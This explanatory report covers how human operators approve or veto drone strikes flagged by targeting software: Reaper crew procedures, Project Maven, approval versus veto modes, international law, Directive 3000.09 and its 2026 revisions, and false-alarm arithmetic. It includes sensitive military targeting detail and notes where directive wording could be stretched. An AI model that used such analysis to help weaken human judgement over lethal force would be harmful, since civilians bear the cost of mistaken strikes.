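# Human-supervised engagement decisions for unmanned combat aircraft that find targets on autonomous reconnaissance missions

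## How an alert from the aircraft becomes a decision to attack or hold fire

An unmanned combat aircraft is an armed aircraft with no crew on board. People on the ground direct it over a radio or satellite link, sometimes from another continent. The best-known example is the American MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller aircraft with a wingspan of 20 metres that can carry up to eight laser-guided Hellfire missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists collecting intelligence as its main job and attacking targets that turn up during a mission as its second.

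Armed forces have been trying for years to hand part of the watching to software. A program can search video for vehicles, weapons or people and send the operator an alert when a possible target is in view. The operator is the person who can approve, refuse or stop an attack, alone or as part of a crew. The engagement decision is the operator's choice to attack a particular target or hold fire. How much the operator really decides depends a good deal on what happened before the alert arrived and what will happen if they do nothing.

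### Who takes part

The Reaper still needs a crew to patrol. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and the sensor operator works the cameras and radar and guides the weapons. A separate crew near the airfield handles take-off and landing, and the pilot and sensor operator fly the rest of the mission from the United States.

Many more people support those two. Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, an undated Air Force article, describes a mission intelligence coordinator who passes information between the crew and the unit it supports, and a group of imagery analysts elsewhere who watch the same live video. An air operations centre assigns the mission and can change it. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists ten pilots and ten sensor operators at the ground control centres and a full-motion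 video crew of thirty for one 24-hour patrol. The video crew, who only watch, therefore outnumber the pilots and sensor operators combined, and watching is the work that software can most readily take over.

"Operator" is shorthand, since several people share the job on a Reaper mission. The person with the authority to approve a strike is usually not in the room with the pilot.

### From detection to alert

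American doctrine divides an attack on a target that appears during a mission into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Department of Defense's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), allows the steps to overlap and repeat. In an invented example, an aircraft patrols above a country road at dusk, and its camera passes over a pickup truck with several men in the back.

Software trained on many labelled pictures compares the image with its set of categories, draws a box around the truck and attaches a confidence score, which measures how strongly the picture matches the category "truck". A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the men are enemies. Unless someone has checked the scores against real results, it may not even mean a 90 percent chance that the object is a truck.

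The US military began using software of this kind on drone video through Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that started in 2017. John Shanahan, the general who oversaw it, described the aim as "finding the juicy parts where there's activity and then labeling the data". According to *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022), teams of three analysts did that work by hand at the time. The software would label the video first, and the analysts would then confirm what it had marked.

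Civilian research describes this process in more detail. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) simulated a search-and-rescue mission in which one person supervised several unarmed drones. A neural network examined the camera images and gave every suspected person a confidence score, which was compared with two thresholds. If the score was above the high threshold, the drone stopped, sent an alert with the score and waited for the operator. If the score was between the two thresholds, the drone kept scanning around the object by itself and sent a weaker alert that expired after a set time. If the closer scan raised the score above the high threshold, the weak alert became a strong one; otherwise the drone dismissed the detection. If the score was below the low threshold, the operator received no alert.

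The researchers required human approval because detectors of this type do worse outdoors than on test images. In earlier work, such detectors had mistaken rocks and tree limbs for people, and the team saw similar problems in its own simulation. A preliminary version also produced so many alerts that operators felt pressured to answer them and often missed other messages.

Setting the thresholds is also a decision, because they determine which trucks a human will review and how many of the alerts will be false alarms. In this simulation, the operator set them or accepted the default values before the search began. On an armed aircraft, an engineer or a commander might set them months earlier.

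### From alert to attack

If the truck scores high enough, the crew receives an alert with an image, a location and the score. In the "fix" step, the crew turns its sensors on the truck to confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and estimates how long it will stay within reach. The crew then tracks the truck. If it disappears under trees, the crew has to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

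Getting authority to attack involves more people. Thompson's *Cleared hot* describes how this worked at a Reaper wing when it also flew the older MQ-1 Predator. The pilot contacted a joint terminal attack controller, who directs air attacks for troops on the ground, and the controller took the request to the ground force commander. The commander consulted an adviser who estimated the likely harm to civilians and property, and a military lawyer who checked the strike against the law of war. If the commander was satisfied, the request went up to the first one-star general in the chain of command. The controller cleared the crew to attack only after that general agreed. The process took from a few minutes to several hours.

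Thompson's account comes from the Air Force's public affairs staff, so it describes the procedure as the service intends it to work. But it shows that the person who first sees the truck, the person who approves the attack and the person who releases the missile can be three different people. Those who act later depend on how those before them describe what they saw.

The Maven Smart System, software that grew out of Project Maven, highlights images for analysts. It then passes the request to strike from analyst to decision-maker to firing unit, and on to the analysts who assess the damage. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied its use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting both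 targets chosen and targets dismissed. Split evenly among 20 people working alone, that would leave 72 seconds for each decision. The comparison with the 2003 cell covers speed and staffing, but not how well each cell judged its targets.

By 2026 the system had spread beyond one corps to every US combatant command, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the system turned an observed threat into a list of options for a commander, taking account of the forces available. A commander who picks from such a list still makes the decision, but from options generated by the software.

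If the attack is approved, the pilot releases the weapon and the sensor operator guides it with a laser. The controller can call off the attack before release. Thompson also describes an abort after release, in which the sensor operator steers the missile to a place where it will harm nobody. Afterwards, the crew and the analysts look at the result. Under doctrine, this first look does not normally justify a recommendation to attack again, although a confirmed miss may.

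### Approval mode and veto mode

In approval mode, the aircraft or weapon attacks only if the operator says yes, while in veto mode it attacks unless the operator stops it. Approval mode is also called management by consent or human "in" the loop, and veto mode is also called management by exception or human "on" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) uses the "loop" terms.

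The Patriot, an American ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can work in both ways. Its software classifies objects on the radar as hostile and sets the order in which to engage them. According to the U.S. Army manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the system then waits for the operator's command in semi-automatic operation (approval mode). In automatic operation (veto mode), it carries out the engagements itself, and the operator can override them. The psychologist John Hawley, who began working with the Patriot in the late 1970s, recalled in a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS that the semi-automatic setting was only slightly more automated than the previous missile system, while the automatic setting was a much bigger step.

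According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), semi-automatic operation is slower than automatic operation and involves more human thought. The two modes differ most when the operator doesn't respond, whether from distraction, confusion or overload, because an attack that needs approval then doesn't happen, while one that the operator can only veto goes ahead. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an article from a NATO-linked centre for air power, generally prefers approval, on the grounds that having to consent keeps people mentally engaged.

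The Reaper procedure is a form of approval mode in which the commander, the general and the controller must each say yes. Adding an alerting program need not change the mode. The US policy directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows software in a "semi-autonomous weapon system" to find possible targets and alert the operator to them, as long as the operator still decides which ones to engage.

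Still, the mode describes only the last moment. A monograph from the US Army War College (2026) urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do once a weapon is active, and to define proper human judgement across the whole engagement process. The rescue drones' thresholds are a good argument for that view, because an operator can have full authority to approve what is on a list even though someone else's settings have already shaped it.

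### Why "truck" does not mean "hostile"

An image classifier identifies objects by their appearance. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, Michael Horowitz described software that checks successive images for a Russian tank. Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the 2023 directive. In a war between states, a tank's appearance is strong evidence that it is a military target, because few people other than soldiers drive tanks. Even then, the image can leave out something that matters to the decision to attack. Horowitz mentions a missile that homes in on an enemy radar, which may be on the roof of a school.

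Appearance reveals very little about whether the men in the pickup truck on the country road are hostile. Calling them "hostile" is a judgement about their status (whether they belong to an enemy force), their conduct (whether they are attacking anyone) or their intent (whether they are about to attack). A man with a rifle may be an insurgent, a policeman, a guard, a herder or a member of an allied militia. Clausen reports that the Reaper's imagery analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun, which is valuable but does not establish who the man is.

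Engineers who try to automate both judgements treat them as separate problems. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) proposes one module to estimate what type of aircraft is approaching and another to predict whether it is attacking. In its examples, a military helicopter is probably hostile if it is attacking and should count as non-hostile if it is not. The "attacking" labels in the data come from rules that the researchers wrote, so the software learns to reproduce those rules without access to the pilot's actual intentions.

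Military terminology makes a similar distinction, though the terms can mislead. "Positive identification" usually means identifying an object as a lawful target with the degree of certainty set by military rules. *JP 3-60* uses the phrase more narrowly, for identification based on observed characteristics such as shape or electronic signals. It uses "combat identification" for a description accurate enough to support an engagement decision, and says that combat identification should continue throughout the attack in case the situation changes.

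A 2019 strike in Syria shows that software can correctly detect a vehicle while the identity of the people inside remains in dispute. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in a helicopter attack that killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, that the US military rejected the claim and never released the results of a second review.

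### What holding fire can mean

Under *JP 3-60*, a crew can hold fire in several ways. It may discard what it has detected, or enter it on the no-strike list of things that forces must not attack. If the object is still unknown, the crew may keep looking. If the target can wait, the crew may pass it to deliberate targeting, a slower process in which planners vet a target before anyone flies against it.

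Refusing, waiting and handing over the decision have different consequences. After a refusal, the system should not raise the same truck as a new alert ten minutes later. Waiting requires the aircraft to stay and somebody to keep watching. A handover works only if the next person receives the first operator's doubts along with the coordinates. A screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" hides these differences and may push an unsure operator towards whichever answer clears the alert.

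Long endurance makes waiting practical. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* entry, the aircraft can stay in the air for 27 hours, or 34 in the extended-range version, and the crews on the ground can work in shifts. An officer Thompson interviewed saw this endurance as an advantage over traditional aircraft, because a crew can watch a target long enough to make sure it is hostile. With an extra hour, the crew might see the men in the pickup unloading tools at a farm.

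Having no pilot on board also allows more time for doubt, because a crew thousands of kilometres away won't die if they are wrong about the truck. A pilot within range of enemy guns has a strong reason to shoot first or leave, and either choice cuts that time short.

There are other reasons to decide quickly. A pilot in Thompson's article recalls killing enemy fighters who were attacking friendly troops from 15 metres away, and troops in that position would not want the crew to take another hour. A target may also be about to drive into a town. According to Aviation Week's *The U.S. Air Force Wants Safety Through Numbers For MQ-9 Replacement*, the United States lost dozens of Reapers in Iran, and a commander who fears losing another may prefer a quick decision. *USAF Wants MQ-9 Reaper Successor At A Fraction Of The Cost* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force now wants a successor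 at $10 million each. Cheaper aircraft should weaken that motive, although a larger fleet could also send each operator more alerts.

*JP 3-60* notes that when one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, finding and fixing a target can happen almost at once, followed by much shorter coordination and approval. A crew whose aircraft can wait for a day can therefore also attack within minutes. The aircraft's endurance gives people time to decide, but whether they use that time has to be established from other evidence.

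### The evidence on how far the operator decides

The evidence comes in several kinds, each suited to a different question. Law and military policy are the sources for what the person deciding must do and how demanding those requirements are. Formal models can be used to calculate, under stated assumptions, how many alerts will be false and how much the person adds to the final choice. Measurements of link delay and lost links bear on whether the operator's answer can reach the aircraft in time.

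In some experiments, researchers give participants imperfect machine advice and count how often they accept it when they should not. Other experiments, and surveys of real crews, examine how much one person can supervise before the checking suffers. Field trials and wartime use show whether target recognition works outside the laboratory and what people do with the results. Investigators of fatal mistakes in strikes and shootdowns reconstruct what the crew saw, what they believed, and whether anyone had a real chance to say no.

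## What law and military policy require of the person who decides

An operator deciding whether to attack a target must follow both international law and national policy. The law of armed conflict limits what anyone may attack, and each government adds its own policy on how its forces build and use weapons. How closely crews follow these rules can vary widely, even when the rules stay the same for years.

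### The law of armed conflict, applied to an alert

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, China and Russia are parties to it, but the United States is not. The United States does accept many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

The rule of distinction allows forces to attack only fighters and military objects. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. So the operator has to consider the status and conduct of the men in the back of the truck, and also whether somebody is using the truck itself for a military purpose.

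The operator often won't know whether a target is civilian or military. Under the treaty, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and a similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified it in 1998, the government declared that the presumption would apply only when substantial doubt remained after an assessment, and would not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The Pentagon disputed for years that customary law contained such a presumption. Since a revision in July 2023, its Law of War Manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives.

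A high confidence score for "truck" does not remove doubt about whether the men are lawful targets. The choice of mode matters more, because in veto mode the attack goes ahead if the operator hesitates, even though the law forbids resolving doubt in favor of attack.

People who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Britain and several other states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Under that definition, a crew with better equipment has to do more. A jet with ten minutes of fuel may have no time for a second look, but an aircraft that can circle for a day usually has time for one. If the crew could have waited for a truck to stop, or asked analysts to trace where it came from, a decision to attack it based on the software's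 alert alone is hard to defend. The decision is easier to defend if the men in the truck are shooting at friendly troops. Because the duty also applies to planners, a commander who accepts an alert threshold without asking how the software performs at that setting has arguably skipped a precaution months before the mission.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can count the people near the truck, and in the Reaper procedure an adviser estimates the likely harm, but somebody still has to judge the military advantage of destroying the truck that night. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the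 attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected. An operator can therefore be wrong without breaking the law, but one who knows that the software often mistakes farm tools for rifles, and approves an attack without checking, has not made reasonable use of the available information.

Even after a strike is approved, attackers must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The treaty does not limit this duty to commanders, so it also covers the sensor operator who sees a child climb into the truck after the general has approved the strike. Steering a missile away after release, as Thompson describes, is one way to comply. Compliance requires that someone is still watching the target and can still send commands to the weapon, so losing the link creates a legal problem as well as a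 technical one.

Governments can set stricter standards than the law does. US forces commonly define positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful. The Obama administration's 2013 guidance for strikes outside areas of active hostilities required near certainty that the intended target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. Neither standard is defined as a percentage, so an engineer cannot turn it directly into an alert threshold.

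The treaty places duties on people and states, who must meet them whatever tools they use, but it does not require a human to approve each target. A government that wants a person to approve every attack beforehand has to make that rule itself.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central clause requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

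According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgement in this clause means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. In a 2018 paper, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. A commander's decision to send the aircraft to a particular valley, with a particular list of targets, can therefore count towards the required judgement alongside the operator's answer to the alert.

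The clause also applies to design. An aircraft can comply if its screens give the operator a fair chance to examine the truck, even if the operator never does. A different paragraph covers the operator's conduct. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to do so, but there is no minimum time for a decision.

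The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, including which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display could meet these requirements and still omit what the operator most needs to know about the truck, such as how often alerts with the same score have been wrong. The directive also requires technologies and data sources to be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel", but that could mean an engineer at a test centre rather than the operator.

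Weapons must also complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must break off or get further input from the operator. This would stop a weapon from pursuing the pickup into the next town an hour after approval.

The directive defines "failure" broadly enough to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so the Pentagon cannot treat the software as the only thing that might go wrong. Reducing failures means bringing unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no figure. It also defines an unintended engagement ambiguously, as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. If an operator deliberately hits a truck in the mistaken belief that the farm workers inside are fighters, a lawyer could argue either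 that the operator intended to hit that truck or that the operator never intended to hit farm workers. On the first reading, a mistaken approval would not count as an unintended engagement.

### How a veto mode changes the aircraft's class

An aircraft that alerts its operator to a truck and waits for an answer is a semi-autonomous weapon system, even if its software also tracks and identifies targets, ranks those the operator has selected, and times the shot. The operator may select individual targets or a specific group of targets.

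An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes systems that an operator can override. An aircraft that attacks trucks unless an operator vetoes the attack is therefore an autonomous weapon system, even if the operator watches the whole mission. The 2012 definition referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

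The class determines whether senior officials must review the weapon. The table applies the 2023 text to several versions of the same aircraft.

| How the aircraft works | Class | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the truck and the operator selects it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator selects one particular enemy convoy and the weapon attacks vehicles within it | Semi-autonomous | No |
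| The operator authorises attacks on any vehicle of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |
| The aircraft attacks the truck unless the operator stops it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| The aircraft has both modes for attacking trucks, and its crew normally uses approval mode | Autonomous | Yes |
| The aircraft uses veto mode only to shoot down missiles aimed at it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |

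The convoy and the vehicle model fall into different classes because a "specific target group" must be a particular formation, not a type of tank or aircraft. This rules out having an operator approve "pickups with guns" at the start of a shift and leave the rest to the software.

The exemption for shooting down missiles covers supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against "materiel" (equipment) targets. The 2012 directive had comparable exemptions only for defending places and vehicles with people in them. Those older exemptions cover only local defence against attacks that are urgent or come in overwhelming numbers, and the new one has no such limit. A commander might therefore argue that an aircraft in veto mode is defending itself when it destroys an air-defence launcher on the ground before the launcher has fired. That would stretch the exemption, but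 the wording does not clearly rule it out.

Semi-autonomous weapons must still pass testing and a legal review, and officials must document why a weapon does not need senior approval. However, these weapons are exempt from a second review, by people outside the programme, of whether the operator can really exercise judgement. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended use, so an aircraft would still be classed as semi-autonomous even if its operators came to approve every alert within two seconds.

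The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft or systems that are not weapons. The same detection software could therefore be subject to it on a Reaper but not on an unarmed drone that passes a truck's location to someone else's missile. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would suit systems such as Maven, which connect sensors and weapons that may be on different aircraft. It would also bring much ordinary military software under weapons rules, and officials would have to decide how to distinguish targeting software from a map display.

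### What the senior review adds

A weapon that needs the review goes through it twice. The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. In the second review, before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.

At the first stage, reviewers verify that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second, they need a demonstration that the interface, training and procedures together let operators exercise judgement, and the programme must have a way of noticing when conditions in the field have changed. If the aircraft with a veto mode learned to recognise trucks in a desert and then moved to farmland, it would need a fresh review if the two environments differed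 substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive all these requirements in cases of urgent military need.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials apply these tests. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to identify any weapon that had gone through the review process. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the Pentagon to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver.

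The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's broader guidelines for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It asked officials about ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 make a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but these answers are a reason not to assume compliance.

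### Lost communications in the 2012 and 2023 texts

The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the system could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. An aircraft that lost contact after the operator had approved the truck as a target could finish that attack, but could not then choose a second truck.

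The 2023 text omits that clause and mentions "communications degradation" only in its definition of failure, as one of many possible causes. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official article published on the day of the release, described the core of the policy as unchanged. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) interpreted the new version as an attempt to make it easier to add such weapons to the arsenal.

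Under the 2023 text, an aircraft designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would have a mode in which it works as an autonomous weapon, so it would fall outside the semi-autonomous exemption and need senior review. It would have been outside the semi-autonomous class in 2012 too, so the practical difference between the two texts may be small. But the 2012 clause on lost links gave engineers a specific behaviour to build and test. The 2023 text leaves them to derive that behaviour from the definitions, and a programme office that wanted a looser design would have more room to argue for one.

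### What changed in 2026

Officials approved a revision of the Pentagon's targeting manual, JP 3-60, in April 2026 but did not release it, so the public edition is still the one from 2018. Bloomberg's reporters saw the unclassified revision, and NDTV published their account. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. A chapter on the future describes systems in which AI would initiate actions and people would monitor them, and states that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

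This would be a move from approval mode towards veto mode, although the chapter is a forecast and does not exempt any weapon from senior review. Elsewhere, the manual warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for what happens in their area. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present, so the statement does not contradict the chapter, but it does not specify which decisions count as critical.

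On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered an annual review of the directive. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the review is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. This is different from requiring human judgement about a target, because an aircraft that attacks every vehicle in an area on a general's orders respects the chain of command even if no person has judged each target.

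The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that outside bodies, commercial or otherwise, need prior approval to disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The order came after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* covers that dispute.

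The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, so Congress should learn of a new version even if the public does not.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the timetable within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could weaken testing and lead to attacks on civilians or friendly troops. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces. One of his six questions was about friendly fire caused by the recommendations of targeting software, as well as by autonomous weapons. That question would cover an approval-mode aircraft that sends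 bad alerts, even though such an aircraft does not require senior review.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, and that the update should tighten the existing definitions. Someone who thinks of a supervised weapon as "not really autonomous" may overlook that a veto mode on this aircraft triggers the review.

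The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put more of the policy into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a requirement of "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep authority over lethal force with humans. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an engagement and fall back on manual control. Programmes would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

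The records could be the most useful part of the draft. If they also included the operator's answers, investigators could see how often operators refused an alert and whether they were right to refuse. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so it isn't meant to slow their use. It would add to the workload of the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

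The bill had not become law by early December. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the Senate fell short of the votes needed to begin debate on 14 July, and the House passed its own version eight days later by 216 to 212. Committee staff were working on a compromise in November. In early December, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* described the talks as in their final stretch, with party leaders considering whether to attach the result to a funding bill. If nothing passes before 3 January 2027, both versions lapse. The wording on human judgement might survive even then, because it largely follows a bill that Senator Jack Reed introduced with Senator Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee.

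The Pentagon is setting up a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the deadline for initial operating capability. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, which will put pressure on any review that takes time.

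### Britain, the Red Cross and the UN talks

In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which it said could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set in advance. A proposal to stop requiring a person to choose each target would therefore change published policy less than it might seem. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, because they are hard to regulate without one.

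The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2021 it proposed banning those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use, and require effective human supervision with time to intervene. An approval-mode aircraft would be outside these rules as long as the operator's approval was genuine. A veto-mode aircraft used against the men in the pickup would fall under the ban on targeting people.

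China has proposed a far narrower category of unacceptable autonomous weapons. Its papers to the United Nations describe them as having several features together, including a complete absence of human intervention and no way to stop the weapon once started. An aircraft with a veto button falls outside this category, however little time the operator has to press it. Russia considers existing law sufficient and opposes a new treaty. It accepts that humans should keep control but wants each state to decide how.

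These governments have held talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a result. In 2023 its members agreed to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Their working text has referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States did not support a ban as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US government argues that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

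### Whether "human judgment" is specific enough to bind anyone

Many campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The group has since said that such control would include predictable technology, accurate information for the user about the target area, and the chance to intervene in time. The Arms Control Association complains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. Without one, it is hard to say which designs would fail to meet the standard. Ten minutes with live video before an attack on the truck could be appropriate, but a defender of the system could also call ten seconds with a still image appropriate.

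Supporters of the American wording reply that one fixed level of human judgment would be wrong for most weapons. A crew defending a base against forty incoming missiles cannot deliberate over each one, while a crew watching a farm road can, so a rule written for the base would be far too lax for the road. Supporters can also point out that "meaningful" is no more exact than "appropriate", and that the law of armed conflict already uses open terms such as "feasible" and "excessive", which commanders and courts have managed to apply.

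The comparison with the law is fair, but the American standard lacks a public record of how it has been applied. Open legal terms gain meaning when tribunals apply them to actual attacks and publish their reasons, as the judges did in the Galić case. The Pentagon's reviewers apply "appropriate" in private and don't identify the weapons they have examined, so outsiders have no decided cases to argue from. Those reviewers never examine the approval-mode aircraft. The standard gives that aircraft's designers reasonable guidance, but it does little to constrain how an operator handles the fortieth alert of a shift. Nobody has to define a good decision on that alert or measure how often the operator makes one.

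## What formal models say about alerts, errors and responsibility

None of the rules on human judgement specifies an error rate. A commander has to estimate how many approved attacks will hit the wrong target from how common real targets are, how accurate the software is and how well the operator checks its results. The usual tool for this is signal detection theory, which radar engineers developed and psychologists later applied to human observers.

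### Hits, misses and false alarms

A detector, which can be a program or a person, examines an object and decides whether it is a target. Flagging a real target is a hit, and overlooking one is a miss. Flagging something harmless is a false alarm, and passing over it is a correct rejection.

The theory assumes that the detector reduces what it observes to a single score, such as how closely a vehicle resembles an armed pickup. Armed pickups usually score higher than farm trucks, but some farm trucks carry long tools and some armed pickups have a tarpaulin over the back, so the two groups' scores form overlapping bell curves. The detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, the usual measure of a bell curve's width. A detector with a d′ of 0 does no better than guessing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification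 (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, count 0.6 as low and 3 as high.

The response threshold is the score above which the detector calls something a target. Lowering it produces more hits but also more false alarms. Getting more hits without more false alarms requires better sensitivity, which might come from a sharper camera, better software or a closer pass. A hit rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, since software that flags every vehicle will also flag every vehicle that is a target.

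### Why most alerts can be wrong

In an invented example, a patrol's camera passes over 10,000 objects, of which 10 are targets, so the base rate is 0.1 percent. The software catches 9 of the 10 targets (90 percent) and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,990 harmless objects. The operator therefore receives 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 8 percent of the alerts are correct.

The software is good, with a d′ of about 3.6, but most of its alerts are wrong because harmless objects outnumber targets by 999 to 1. On a battlefield where 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, the same software would send 900 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 91 percent would be right. A commander who had only seen it tested on a range full of tanks would badly overestimate the share of its alerts that would be right above a farm road.

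A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but misses more targets. Suppose the engineers raise it until the software flags only 0.1 percent of harmless objects. If its sensitivity stays the same, the bell curves imply that it will catch about 70 percent of the targets. The operator then receives 17 alerts instead of 109, and 7 of them are right. But three targets now pass without an alert, so the operator doesn't learn about them.

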